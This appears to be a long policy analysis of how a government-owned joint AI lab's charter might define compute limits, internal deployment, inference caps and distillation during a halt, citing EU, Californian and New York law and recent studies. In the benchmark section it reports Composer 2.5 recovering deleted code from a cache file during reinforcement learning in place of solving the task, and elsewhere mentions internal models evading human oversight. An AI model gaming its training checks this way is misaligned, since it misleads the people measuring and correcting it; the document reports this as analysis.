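The main objection to a FLOP limit is that it can stop harmless runs and permit dangerous ones. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a model that only transcribes speech can take 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The European Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy", but uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it reflects both model size and the amount of data. To reduce errors, the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. The transcription model falls outside the rules for general-purpose models even though it exceeds the usual threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can fall inside them with less.

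MIRI accepts much of the objection. It would rather limit models' abilities, but it argues that nobody can reliably predict them before training. Inspectors can check an estimate of computation in advance. Because the point where the danger starts is unknown, MIRI proposes a low limit, slightly below the computation some leading models used in 2025.

Better methods are a harder problem for a fixed limit. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, as in the earlier example. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer alone, the network design behind current language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. MIRI is especially worried about inventions that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because they might arrive with little warning.

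MIRI replies that the limits are only one part of the treaty. The technical body can lower them, and can test approved models to see how capable a given amount of computation now makes them. Most importantly, the treaty restricts research into more efficient training. MIRI calls this restriction unfortunate but necessary, because AI can improve through either more computation or better methods, and limiting only one would still allow progress through the other.

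That defence is much weaker for a joint lab. The lab would exist to do the research that MIRI wants to restrict, and its staff would probably keep looking for better methods during a halt. If the charter copied only the FLOP limits, the lab could be able to do far more with each permitted run after a long halt.

MIRI also designed its limits for a world where no dangerous model exists. It argues that once a model can cause a catastrophe through inference, or do much of AI research, governments have to control use as well as training. In August 2025 it judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. A frontier lab might already have such a model when its members vote for a halt, and even an exact definition of training would leave the staff free to run it.

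## Whether use by the lab's own staff counts as deployment

Under the example charter, internal use of a finished model needs seven votes if it counts as deployment and five if it is an ordinary decision. Staff might use the model to draft letters, or run it as AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, to help build its successor. Laws differ on whether such use is deployment. Most follow the pattern of product rules, under which a company develops something and then sells it, so internal use doesn't fit them well.

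### Legal definitions in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the market or puts one into service. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union". A system is a model together with the software and connections that let it act. "Putting into service" applies only to systems, so on a quick reading the Act covers a general-purpose model only once it reaches the market.

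Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market or enters service.

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model to itself never deploys it. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes separate duties in the law that cover internal use. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review their risk assessments before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and they must send the state a confidential summary every quarter. They have to publish a report about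 a new model only when they release it outside the company.

New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in January 2026, has nearly the same definition and the same duties on internal use as California's law. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Developers must register with the state, which California doesn't require, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. Neither law defines how much internal use is "extensive".

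A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines deployment more narrowly, as releasing a model or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. Developers would have to hand over code, data and weights on request and could not deploy a model without complying, but that ban would not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

### The arguments over the AI Act

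Whether the AI Act covers internal use is still an open question. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act probably covers most internal use.

The simplest argument for coverage is that a lab that gives its European staff an AI system is supplying the system for its "own use", in the Act's words. The Act's definition of a system doesn't distinguish between users inside and outside the organisation. The Act also covers any body in the EU that uses a system under its own authority. It could even cover a lab outside the EU if the lab sent a system's output to staff in Europe who used it.

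These arguments concern systems, not models. For models, Pistillo relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding articles. Under that recital, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This would cover most serious internal use, because a model working as a coding agent needs access to files, tools and computers, which make it part of a system. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker internal systems while exempting those built on its most capable models.

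Pistillo doubts that the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" includes use in the developer's own business, and reading it that way would remove most of the difference between the two terms. Recital 97 is also a strong argument against coverage, because it says that duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

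Article 2(8) excludes work on a model before anyone puts it to use. Internal use is work done with the model, so the exclusion is less of an obstacle to covering it than it seems. When agents running on one model write the training code for the next, the lab is using the first model and developing the second. On Pistillo's reading, the Act would apply to the use of the first model, but not to the second until the lab starts using it too.

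The exclusion for scientific research is harder to interpret because the Act contrasts scientific with "product-oriented" research and defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. There, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes work to scale up production. By analogy, training a small model to behave deceptively in order to study deception would be scientific, and finding ways to use AI chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and a discovery made purely for science may end up in the next commercial model.

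A joint lab would make this distinction even less clear. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify for the research exclusion, but a lab owned by governments might never sell anything. Its members could compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and describe each new model as an experiment. They could also say that the lab's internal processes aren't essential to any product. If a charter copied the EU's exclusions, work on a successor model could escape the deployment vote.

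### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the European and American rules. The rules are vague about which internal uses they cover, assessments can't keep up with a changing system, and regulators know too little about what happens inside a company.

In their example of a changing system, a company assesses a model in January. During February, staff fine-tune it every day, connect it to more tools and change how they work with it. By March it may be able to do much more, but the company decides which changes are big enough to report and may consider each of them minor. Internal use also has no launch date. Members of a joint lab could let a few engineers try a model for finding bugs, and a year later agents could be doing much of the research without anyone having proposed a deployment.

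When a company releases a model, customers, journalists and outside researchers can all see what it does, but they cannot see how the company uses a model internally. A regulator with the power to demand documents may therefore not know which companies to ask. This would be less of a problem in a joint lab, because the members know the lab exists and could give themselves a right of inspection in its charter. They would still depend on the staff to describe what the agents do each day. California and New York also depend on developers, who send them summaries rather than the underlying test results.

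Internal use carries less risk of deliberate misuse by strangers than release does, because the lab knows and employs the users. But Kwon and Casper point out that companies often remove safeguards from the versions their staff use. Some use "helpful-only" models, which are meant to comply with any request. Internal systems can also have permissions that no customer would get, such as the ability to change experimental code or start training runs.

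### How much AI speeds up AI research

Internal use would matter much less if it only saved staff some typing. The most detailed evidence on how much it speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

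METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

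METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the lab now progresses at twice its old rate and the causes' effects are additive, it would still progress at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. A ban on using AI for research would then slow the lab by 40%. The slowdown would be about 18% if the lab now progresses at 1.3 times its old rate, and about 53% if it progresses at 3 times that rate.

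The effect on individual researchers may be much larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate this effect. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through more computation and better methods. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four without extra computation would require methods to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computation for their experiments. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the output of new methods with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times the labour, which she raises to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

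These figures depend on their assumptions, and staff can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more concrete measure, reporting that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

METR's estimate has two larger weaknesses. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so research that requires more judgement may have sped up less. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including, by Cotra's account, METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure. Members of a joint lab would need the full data to check such an estimate, and the scores of released models wouldn't be enough.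 Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of internal models are included.

OpenAI has instead measured how often its agents finish the work that researchers give them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), put the agents' success rate at 46% on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI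 agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

The 46% figure shows that internal use is already a large part of how OpenAI works. Because researchers chose which tasks to hand over, it isn't the share of OpenAI's research that agents can do, and it can't be converted into a rate of progress. Some researchers use up to $23,000 of computation a day on coding agents, which would surely be "extensive" on any reading of California's law. OpenAI says that people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

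Both companies' results suggest that members of a joint lab can't postpone a decision about a model's effects by refusing to release it. Suppose six members want to release a model and three block them. If internal use is an ordinary decision, the six can still use the model to build a stronger one sooner. The three would then face another deployment vote earlier than they expected, over a model they may consider more dangerous. But if internal use counts as deployment, the three could block that too, which could also slow safety research that agents would have helped with.

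### Testers, contractors, partners and agents with internet access

A red team, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses, often includes people from outside the lab. Pistillo cites some researchers who would still call a model internal if a few outside experts had access, and others who would use the term only if access were limited to the developing organisation. California avoids this problem by exempting access that a developer gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A charter would probably need a similar exception, or three members could prevent outsiders from testing a model before the vote on its release. The exception would also help the members who wanted to call a year of drug research an "extended test", so its effect would depend largely on who judged the main purpose of the access.

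It is harder to decide whether contractors count as the lab's staff. Under Forethought's plan, the contractor's engineers might be the only people working with the model every day, so treating them as outsiders would count almost all the work as deployment. But if the whole company counted as part of the lab, its sales department could use the model too. The charter could count as staff only named people who work on the project under the lab's security rules. It would still have to say what those people may do with the model.

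Release to approved partners is closer to ordinary deployment. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. These partners are third parties using the model for their own work, so even release to a few of them is deployment under California's definition. In a joint lab, a vote to deploy "the model" would leave unclear whether members had approved the generally available version, the restricted-access version or both. The list of partners could also grow from five to 500 without another vote if managers approved each application.

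An agent with internet access raises the opposite problem, because its actions can affect people outside the lab even when all its users are employees. It might email people, submit code to a public software project or rent computers from another company. Under California law this isn't deployment, because nobody outside the lab can use the model, but the duties on internal use still apply. The AI Act's phrase "own use" seems to cover it if it takes place in the EU. The lab's schedule may list a sealed test and a test on the open internet in the same way, although only the internet test can harm people who never agreed to take part.

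### Tests based on user, purpose and effect

A charter could define deployment by who uses a model, what they use it for or what the model can affect. Suppose a contractor's engineers direct 500 agents that run on an unreleased model. The agents write training code for the model's successor, start small training runs and download software from the internet.

If the test is who uses the model, use by the contractor's engineers is deployment, provided that the contractor counts as a third party. California's exception for development might not apply, because the engineers are developing a different model from the one they are using. This test is the easiest to check, since the lab can keep a list of everyone with access. It is also easy to avoid, because the lab could hire the engineers, and their use of the same agents for the same work would become internal.

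If the test for deployment is purpose, with an exemption for research and testing, whether staff use counts depends on how members describe it. Supporters would say the engineers are doing research on a new model, opponents would say they are getting valuable work out of an old one, and both would be right. Under the example charter, five members could adopt the supporters' description and avoid the deployment vote.

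Under a test based on effects, a model counts as deployed if it can change anything outside a sealed environment, including the training of its successor. The 500 agents clearly can, regardless of who employs the engineers or what the project is called. The lab could check this fairly well from the agents' permissions, such as whether they can start a training run or send data out. But staff could also copy a model's suggestions into the training code by hand. To cover that, the charter would have to require the lab to measure how much the model speeds up research.

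Anthropic has tried to set a threshold of that kind. As Cotra explains, its safety policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause of the increase. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In a private version, it called a true figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November Anthropic said it might meet the threshold for doubled progress "imminently", while Cotra thought it already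 had. Members of a joint lab with opposing interests would probably find it even harder to agree on such a number.

The tests also disagree about simpler cases.

| Use of an unreleased model | By user | By purpose | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's agents help build the successor | Deployment | Disputed | Deployment |
| Staff draft personnel letters | Ordinary decision | Deployment | Ordinary decision |
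| Outside red team works on a sealed network | Deployment | Ordinary decision | Ordinary decision |
| Approved hospitals connect it to patient records | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment |
| Staff test agents on the open internet | Ordinary decision | Ordinary decision | Deployment |

If the charter required a deployment vote for any use that met at least one of the tests for deployment, three members could block a sealed red-team exercise or stop the personnel office from using the model for letters. If it required a vote only for uses that met every test, the hospitals' use would need one, but the lab's own employees could direct agents to build the model's successor without one.

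## How much a model can improve without new pretraining

If a halt stops only the pretraining of new models, a joint lab can still improve the models it has already trained. Engineers could continue a model's pretraining, fine-tune it, apply more reinforcement learning, build better software around it, or let it use more computation on each task. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure the effect of each method, mostly on coding, mathematics and science.

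### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten more points on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with ten more on a coding test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore convert each improvement into the training computation that would have had the same effect. They take a model trained with computation C and measure its score with and without the improvement. Then they estimate C′, the computation needed to train an unimproved model that reaches the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C, so a gain of 5 means that the improvement raises the score on that test as much as using five times the training computation would.

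Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, not their own experiments, for techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. Most techniques had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The cost of using the improved model varied much more. Step-by-step reasoning made each answer about 10 times as expensive, and picking the best of 100 candidates made it about 200 times. Many gains were also narrow. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human feedback, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests.

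Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, broadened the gains. Reinforcement learning teaches these models to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the research group Epoch AI applied the same measure to them. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pretraining computation to estimate how much pretraining would have matched o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, matching o1 at its high setting would have taken about 9 times the pretraining computation of GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. OpenAI probably achieved this gain with less than 20% more training computation.

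If the same gain applied to the trillion-weight model from the earlier example, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain, the lab would need 9 × 1.2 × 10²⁶, or about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, to do as well on science questions through pretraining alone. The reasoning training would replace about 9.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of extra pretraining. At 20% of the original computation, it would use 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fortieth as much. On science questions, the result would match a model above Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, although the lab would have used only about 1.4 × 10²⁶ in total.

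Part of that gain comes from longer answers, not training. Epoch AI tried to separate the two using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it assumed was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. It attributed about half of the newer model's gain to training and half to longer answers. The factors multiply, so if o1's gain split evenly, each would account for a factor of about 3.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this overstates the contribution of training, because the newer Claude wrote answers about twice as long even with its reasoning mode off. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared the two models at equal answer lengths. By this comparison, longer answers accounted for 63% of the improvement on GPQA Diamond, 82% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 92% on a harder set. The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens.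 If Ord is right, a lab whose models have already learned to reason at length would keep most of this gain even if a halt stopped all further training.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining usually uses a smaller, higher-quality dataset than the original run, with more code, mathematics or science. Developers often call this mid-training when it comes just before post-training. It adds knowledge and makes reinforcement learning work better, because a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before there is any success to reward.

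Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. Cursor, which makes a code editor, started with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights that anyone can download. It continued the model's pretraining on a dataset of mostly code, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. When Cursor tested both models with its own software, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' real work, and from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a bug-fixing test, rose from 65.1 to 73.7, but Kimi's developer reports 73.0 for the original model, so that gain may come mostly from how Cursor ran the test.

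Cursor later improved on this without a new base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model built from the same Kimi checkpoint with 25 times as many synthetic training tasks. According to the newsletter *Model Drop*, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench and 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. But Cursor is training its next model from scratch with ten times the total computation, so it evidently expects new pretraining to add something that further work on Kimi would not.

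Composer's scores reflect both continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) measures their effects separately across six model families. Together they raised the average score on six benchmarks from under 12 points to between 29 and 42. Continued pretraining added 14 to 18 points and reinforcement learning another 8 to 12, while reinforcement learning without continued pretraining raised scores much less. Those models started from very low scores, so a frontier model would probably gain less. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), for example, continued pretraining added only about two points on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified, although that advantage lasted through a short stage of reinforcement learning.

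A model can improve with a modest amount of extra computation. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports steady improvement on SWE-bench Verified as a model with 72 billion weights trained on 50, 100 and then about 150 billion extra tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the largest of these runs took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. The MIRI draft would let inspectors approve a run of that size.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

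Fine-tuning on examples takes so little computation that most limits on computation would hardly affect it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that teaching one model to look up answers in a web browser took about 0.01% of the computation used to pretrain it, for a gain above 13 on a question-answering test. The same share of the trillion-weight model's pretraining would be 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

Reinforcement learning takes more computation, and its returns eventually fall. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve as training computation C grows:

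R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation needed to make half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model makes 75% of the possible gain with three times C_mid and 90% with nine times. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion weights, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

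A lab that repeated the same reinforcement learning throughout a long halt would therefore approach a ceiling. But Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling depends on the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer alone raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, so engineers could use small experiments during a halt to find methods that make a large run more productive. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning extends what a model can do only if pretraining left room for improvement and the training tasks are just beyond the model's current ability.

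Companies have quickly increased the computation they use for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and OpenAI increased the amount more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the reduction to OpenAI getting better returns from post-training than from more pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a sudden jump in ability and then progress two to three times as fast. But developers increased reinforcement learning and inference at about the same time, so the overall effect of the training is harder to measure. A joint lab that started with a reasoning model would already have had that jump.

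### Tools and scaffolding

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, returns the results, stores notes and determines when the model stops. Changing the scaffold does not change the model's weights.

The largest recent gains come from *HarnessX* (2026), in which one AI model repeatedly rewrote the scaffold for another. This raised scores in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 14.5 points on average. GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 45.5 to 63.6. But Cursor's report cites 74.9 for the older GPT-5 on the same benchmark, so the original scaffold may have been poor or the tasks harder than usual.

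Switching between good scaffolds seems to matter much less. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks and attributes 0.3% of the variation in success to the scaffold and 2.7% to the model. The scaffold did affect cost, since Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task under one scaffold as under another. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a simple general-purpose scaffold did slightly better than those OpenAI and Anthropic make for their own models, although the comparison covered only 53 tasks.

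Scaffolding helps weaker models more. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by stronger models raised GPT-5.4-mini's scores by an average of 0.275 on problems about what other people believe, but more capable models benefited less. Some of the gains from scaffolding may come from extra computation at inference. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that better scaffolds for unfamiliar puzzle games also used more computation, but could not determine how much of the improvement came from it.

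### Ord's argument about inference and governance

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that inference scaling weakens any policy that identifies dangerous models by their training computation. Drawing on work by Epoch AI, he estimates that increasing inference on a task tenfold can help as much as increasing pretraining three- to tenfold. This usually holds until performance levels off after a few further tenfold increases in inference.

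In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. That much extra inference could be worth anywhere from 81 to 10,000 times the pretraining, which would make the model equivalent to one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Such a wide range would make it very hard to write an exchange rate between training and inference into a charter.

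Ord also expects some effects that would reduce risk. If a model needs 100 times the inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, and a thief who steals the weights still has to pay to run them. But someone who wants help with a single dangerous task, such as making a biological weapon, could afford a great deal of inference for it. Ord adds that a lab could train a new model to match what an old one achieves with extra inference, then repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned this way to play Go far better than any human. A halt on changes to weights would prevent the training step, but the lab could still produce the results and store them for later training.

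The first version of Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) predicted that inference scaling would derail governance based on training computation. By October, Ord thought it would only complicate such governance, because the most capable models would probably still need a lot of training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) agrees that training thresholds remain useful for a first check but calls them insufficient, since none of the regimes he examines places duties on inference. Ord notes a partial exception in the EU, whose code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to consider inference when they assess risks.

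A commenter on *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* disputed Ord's premise that pretraining has stalled, arguing that companies were still waiting for larger data centres and that reinforcement learning would turn out to be the one-time boost. Even if the commenter is right, inference scaling would still matter during a halt, when developers could not do larger pretraining runs.

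### What more inference buys and costs

The most systematic measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with larger token budgets than usual. The table gives the average gains.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | New limit, tokens | Gain, points |
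|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The coding gains are small partly because testers already use large token budgets. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on coding tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. Extra inference helps most when a model can check its work, for instance by running code. The figures may overstate what users would get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of up to 999 submissions was right. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each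 submission was correct.

The effect is largest in cybersecurity. AISI measures a task's length by the hours it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. In earlier tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further point takes more tokens than the last.

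Ord suggests in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that the cost of running agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. But a frontier lab could still run agents on many long tasks. An attempt that uses 50 million tokens takes the trillion-weight model about 10²⁰ FLOP, so the compute used to pretrain the model would be enough for 1.2 million such attempts. At Cursor's prices for Composer 2.5, each attempt would cost between $25 and $125.

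### Limiting inference during a halt

An inspector enforcing a halt on weight changes could find the weight files identical before and after a month of heavy use, even if the lab had given the model enough extra inference compute to solve problems it couldn't usually solve. To prevent that, the members would have to limit inference compute, either per task or for the whole lab.

A cap on each task would mainly affect people with long jobs. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take, and that week-long tasks need billions. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would make little difference to someone with a medical question but could stop a programmer's agent halfway through a day's work. Users could get around the cap by splitting a job into several requests and passing a summary from each to the next. To catch them, the lab would have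 to link and inspect their requests, and Ansari warns that monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring training runs. A cap on the total used by everyone would avoid this monitoring, but users would then compete for the same computation.

A low token cap would also hurt safety research, because evaluators could declare a dangerous model safe. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and no model finished a simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million. If the members exempted evaluators from the cap, the lab could do valuable work and call it a test, as in the earlier example of the ministries.

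Enforcement would also be difficult. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that companies already use the basic technology behind 15 of them. None was adequate against a technically advanced state that ran the model itself, and a joint lab would belong to several such states.

### Do benchmark gains carry over?

Benchmarks become less informative as models approach the maximum score. Cursor notes that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as GPT-5, although their scores differ much more on broader tests. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that models could reproduce some solutions from memory. Training can also reward shortcuts. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache file instead of working it out.

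Companies choose what to publish, and Cursor's largest gain is on a benchmark that Cursor wrote. Most tests also have answers that a program can check, which is where reinforcement learning and inference scaling work best. Epoch AI found almost no benefit from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up to the 2023 study, concluded that the data were too limited for good forecasts. A gain of 9 on science questions therefore doesn't show that a model would improve as much at planning experiments or persuading people.

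### Which activities could add most

The largest gains available during a halt depend on how much of the lab's work it covers.

| What the halt stops | Activity that could add most | Likely size of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of new models | Continued pretraining followed by reinforcement learning | Large in fields the lab chooses, such as coding |
| All pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Large for a model that has had little of it, otherwise falling |
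| Every change to weights | Inference scaling | Large for long tasks with checkable results, small elsewhere |

Better scaffolding would probably add least to a strong model that already has a good scaffold, though it could make long tasks cheaper. Reinforcement learning would matter most if the halt began just after pretraining, since the lab would have a powerful model with almost no post-training.

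A halt also frees the chips the lab was using for training. Under the example charter, four members could stop every change to the weights, and the other five could then vote, as an ordinary decision, to run the existing model on those chips.

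## Whether synthetic data and distilled models pass on what a vote withheld

A model can affect people outside the lab even if it is never released. When three members block a release, the other six may still be able to decide, by the ordinary process, to run the model inside the lab and send out what it produces. A proof or a battery design serves a single purpose for its recipient, but training data could give another model some of the abilities that the three members voted to withhold.

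### What an unapproved model can produce

The simplest outputs are answers and designs. A hospital that receives a promising drug molecule benefits from the model once, and has to go back to the lab for the next one. Computer code is different because it keeps working without the model. In *Program Distillation* (2026), language models passed some of their ability into ordinary programs. A separate model ran the trials, to isolate the effect of the model that proposed each program. Programs from two stronger models scored 0.718 and 0.705, and programs from two weaker ones scored 0.642 and 0.646. Four models are too few to be sure of the size of the effect. Still, a lab could hand over such a program without sharing weights or training data.

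The model can also write synthetic data, such as a million worked solutions to mathematics problems. Engineers can then distil its abilities into a second model, called a student, by training it on those solutions. Under the example charter, releasing a new student would take seven votes, like any other release. But the six could publish the dataset as an ordinary decision and let a company train a model on it. They could also train an already approved model on the data and call the result an update.

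### How distillation works

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes distillation as a cheap way to pass abilities from a large model, the teacher, to a smaller one, the student, with little loss of performance. Engineers give the teacher many prompts, keep its good answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and train the student to predict that text one token at a time. Engineers who have the teacher's weights can also use the probabilities it gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone.

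The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had used its reasoning model R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned six existing models on them, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek reported scores of 79.8% for R1, 72.6% for the fine-tuned model with 32 billion weights, and 28.9% for the smallest model. When DeepSeek trained the original 32-billion-weight model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, it scored only 47%.

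Distillation on this scale takes little computation. Suppose each of the 800,000 examples has 10,000 tokens, or 8 billion in total. Training a model with 32 billion weights on them once takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a sixth of what the MIRI draft lets anyone use without approval. Generating the examples with the trillion-weight model takes about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which the draft probably wouldn't count.

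### How much ability a student keeps

Student models can improve a lot by training on a frontier model's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion weights, on the written reasoning of three commercial models. The table gives Llama's scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH, which is harder.

| Training data | GSM8K, % | MATH, % |
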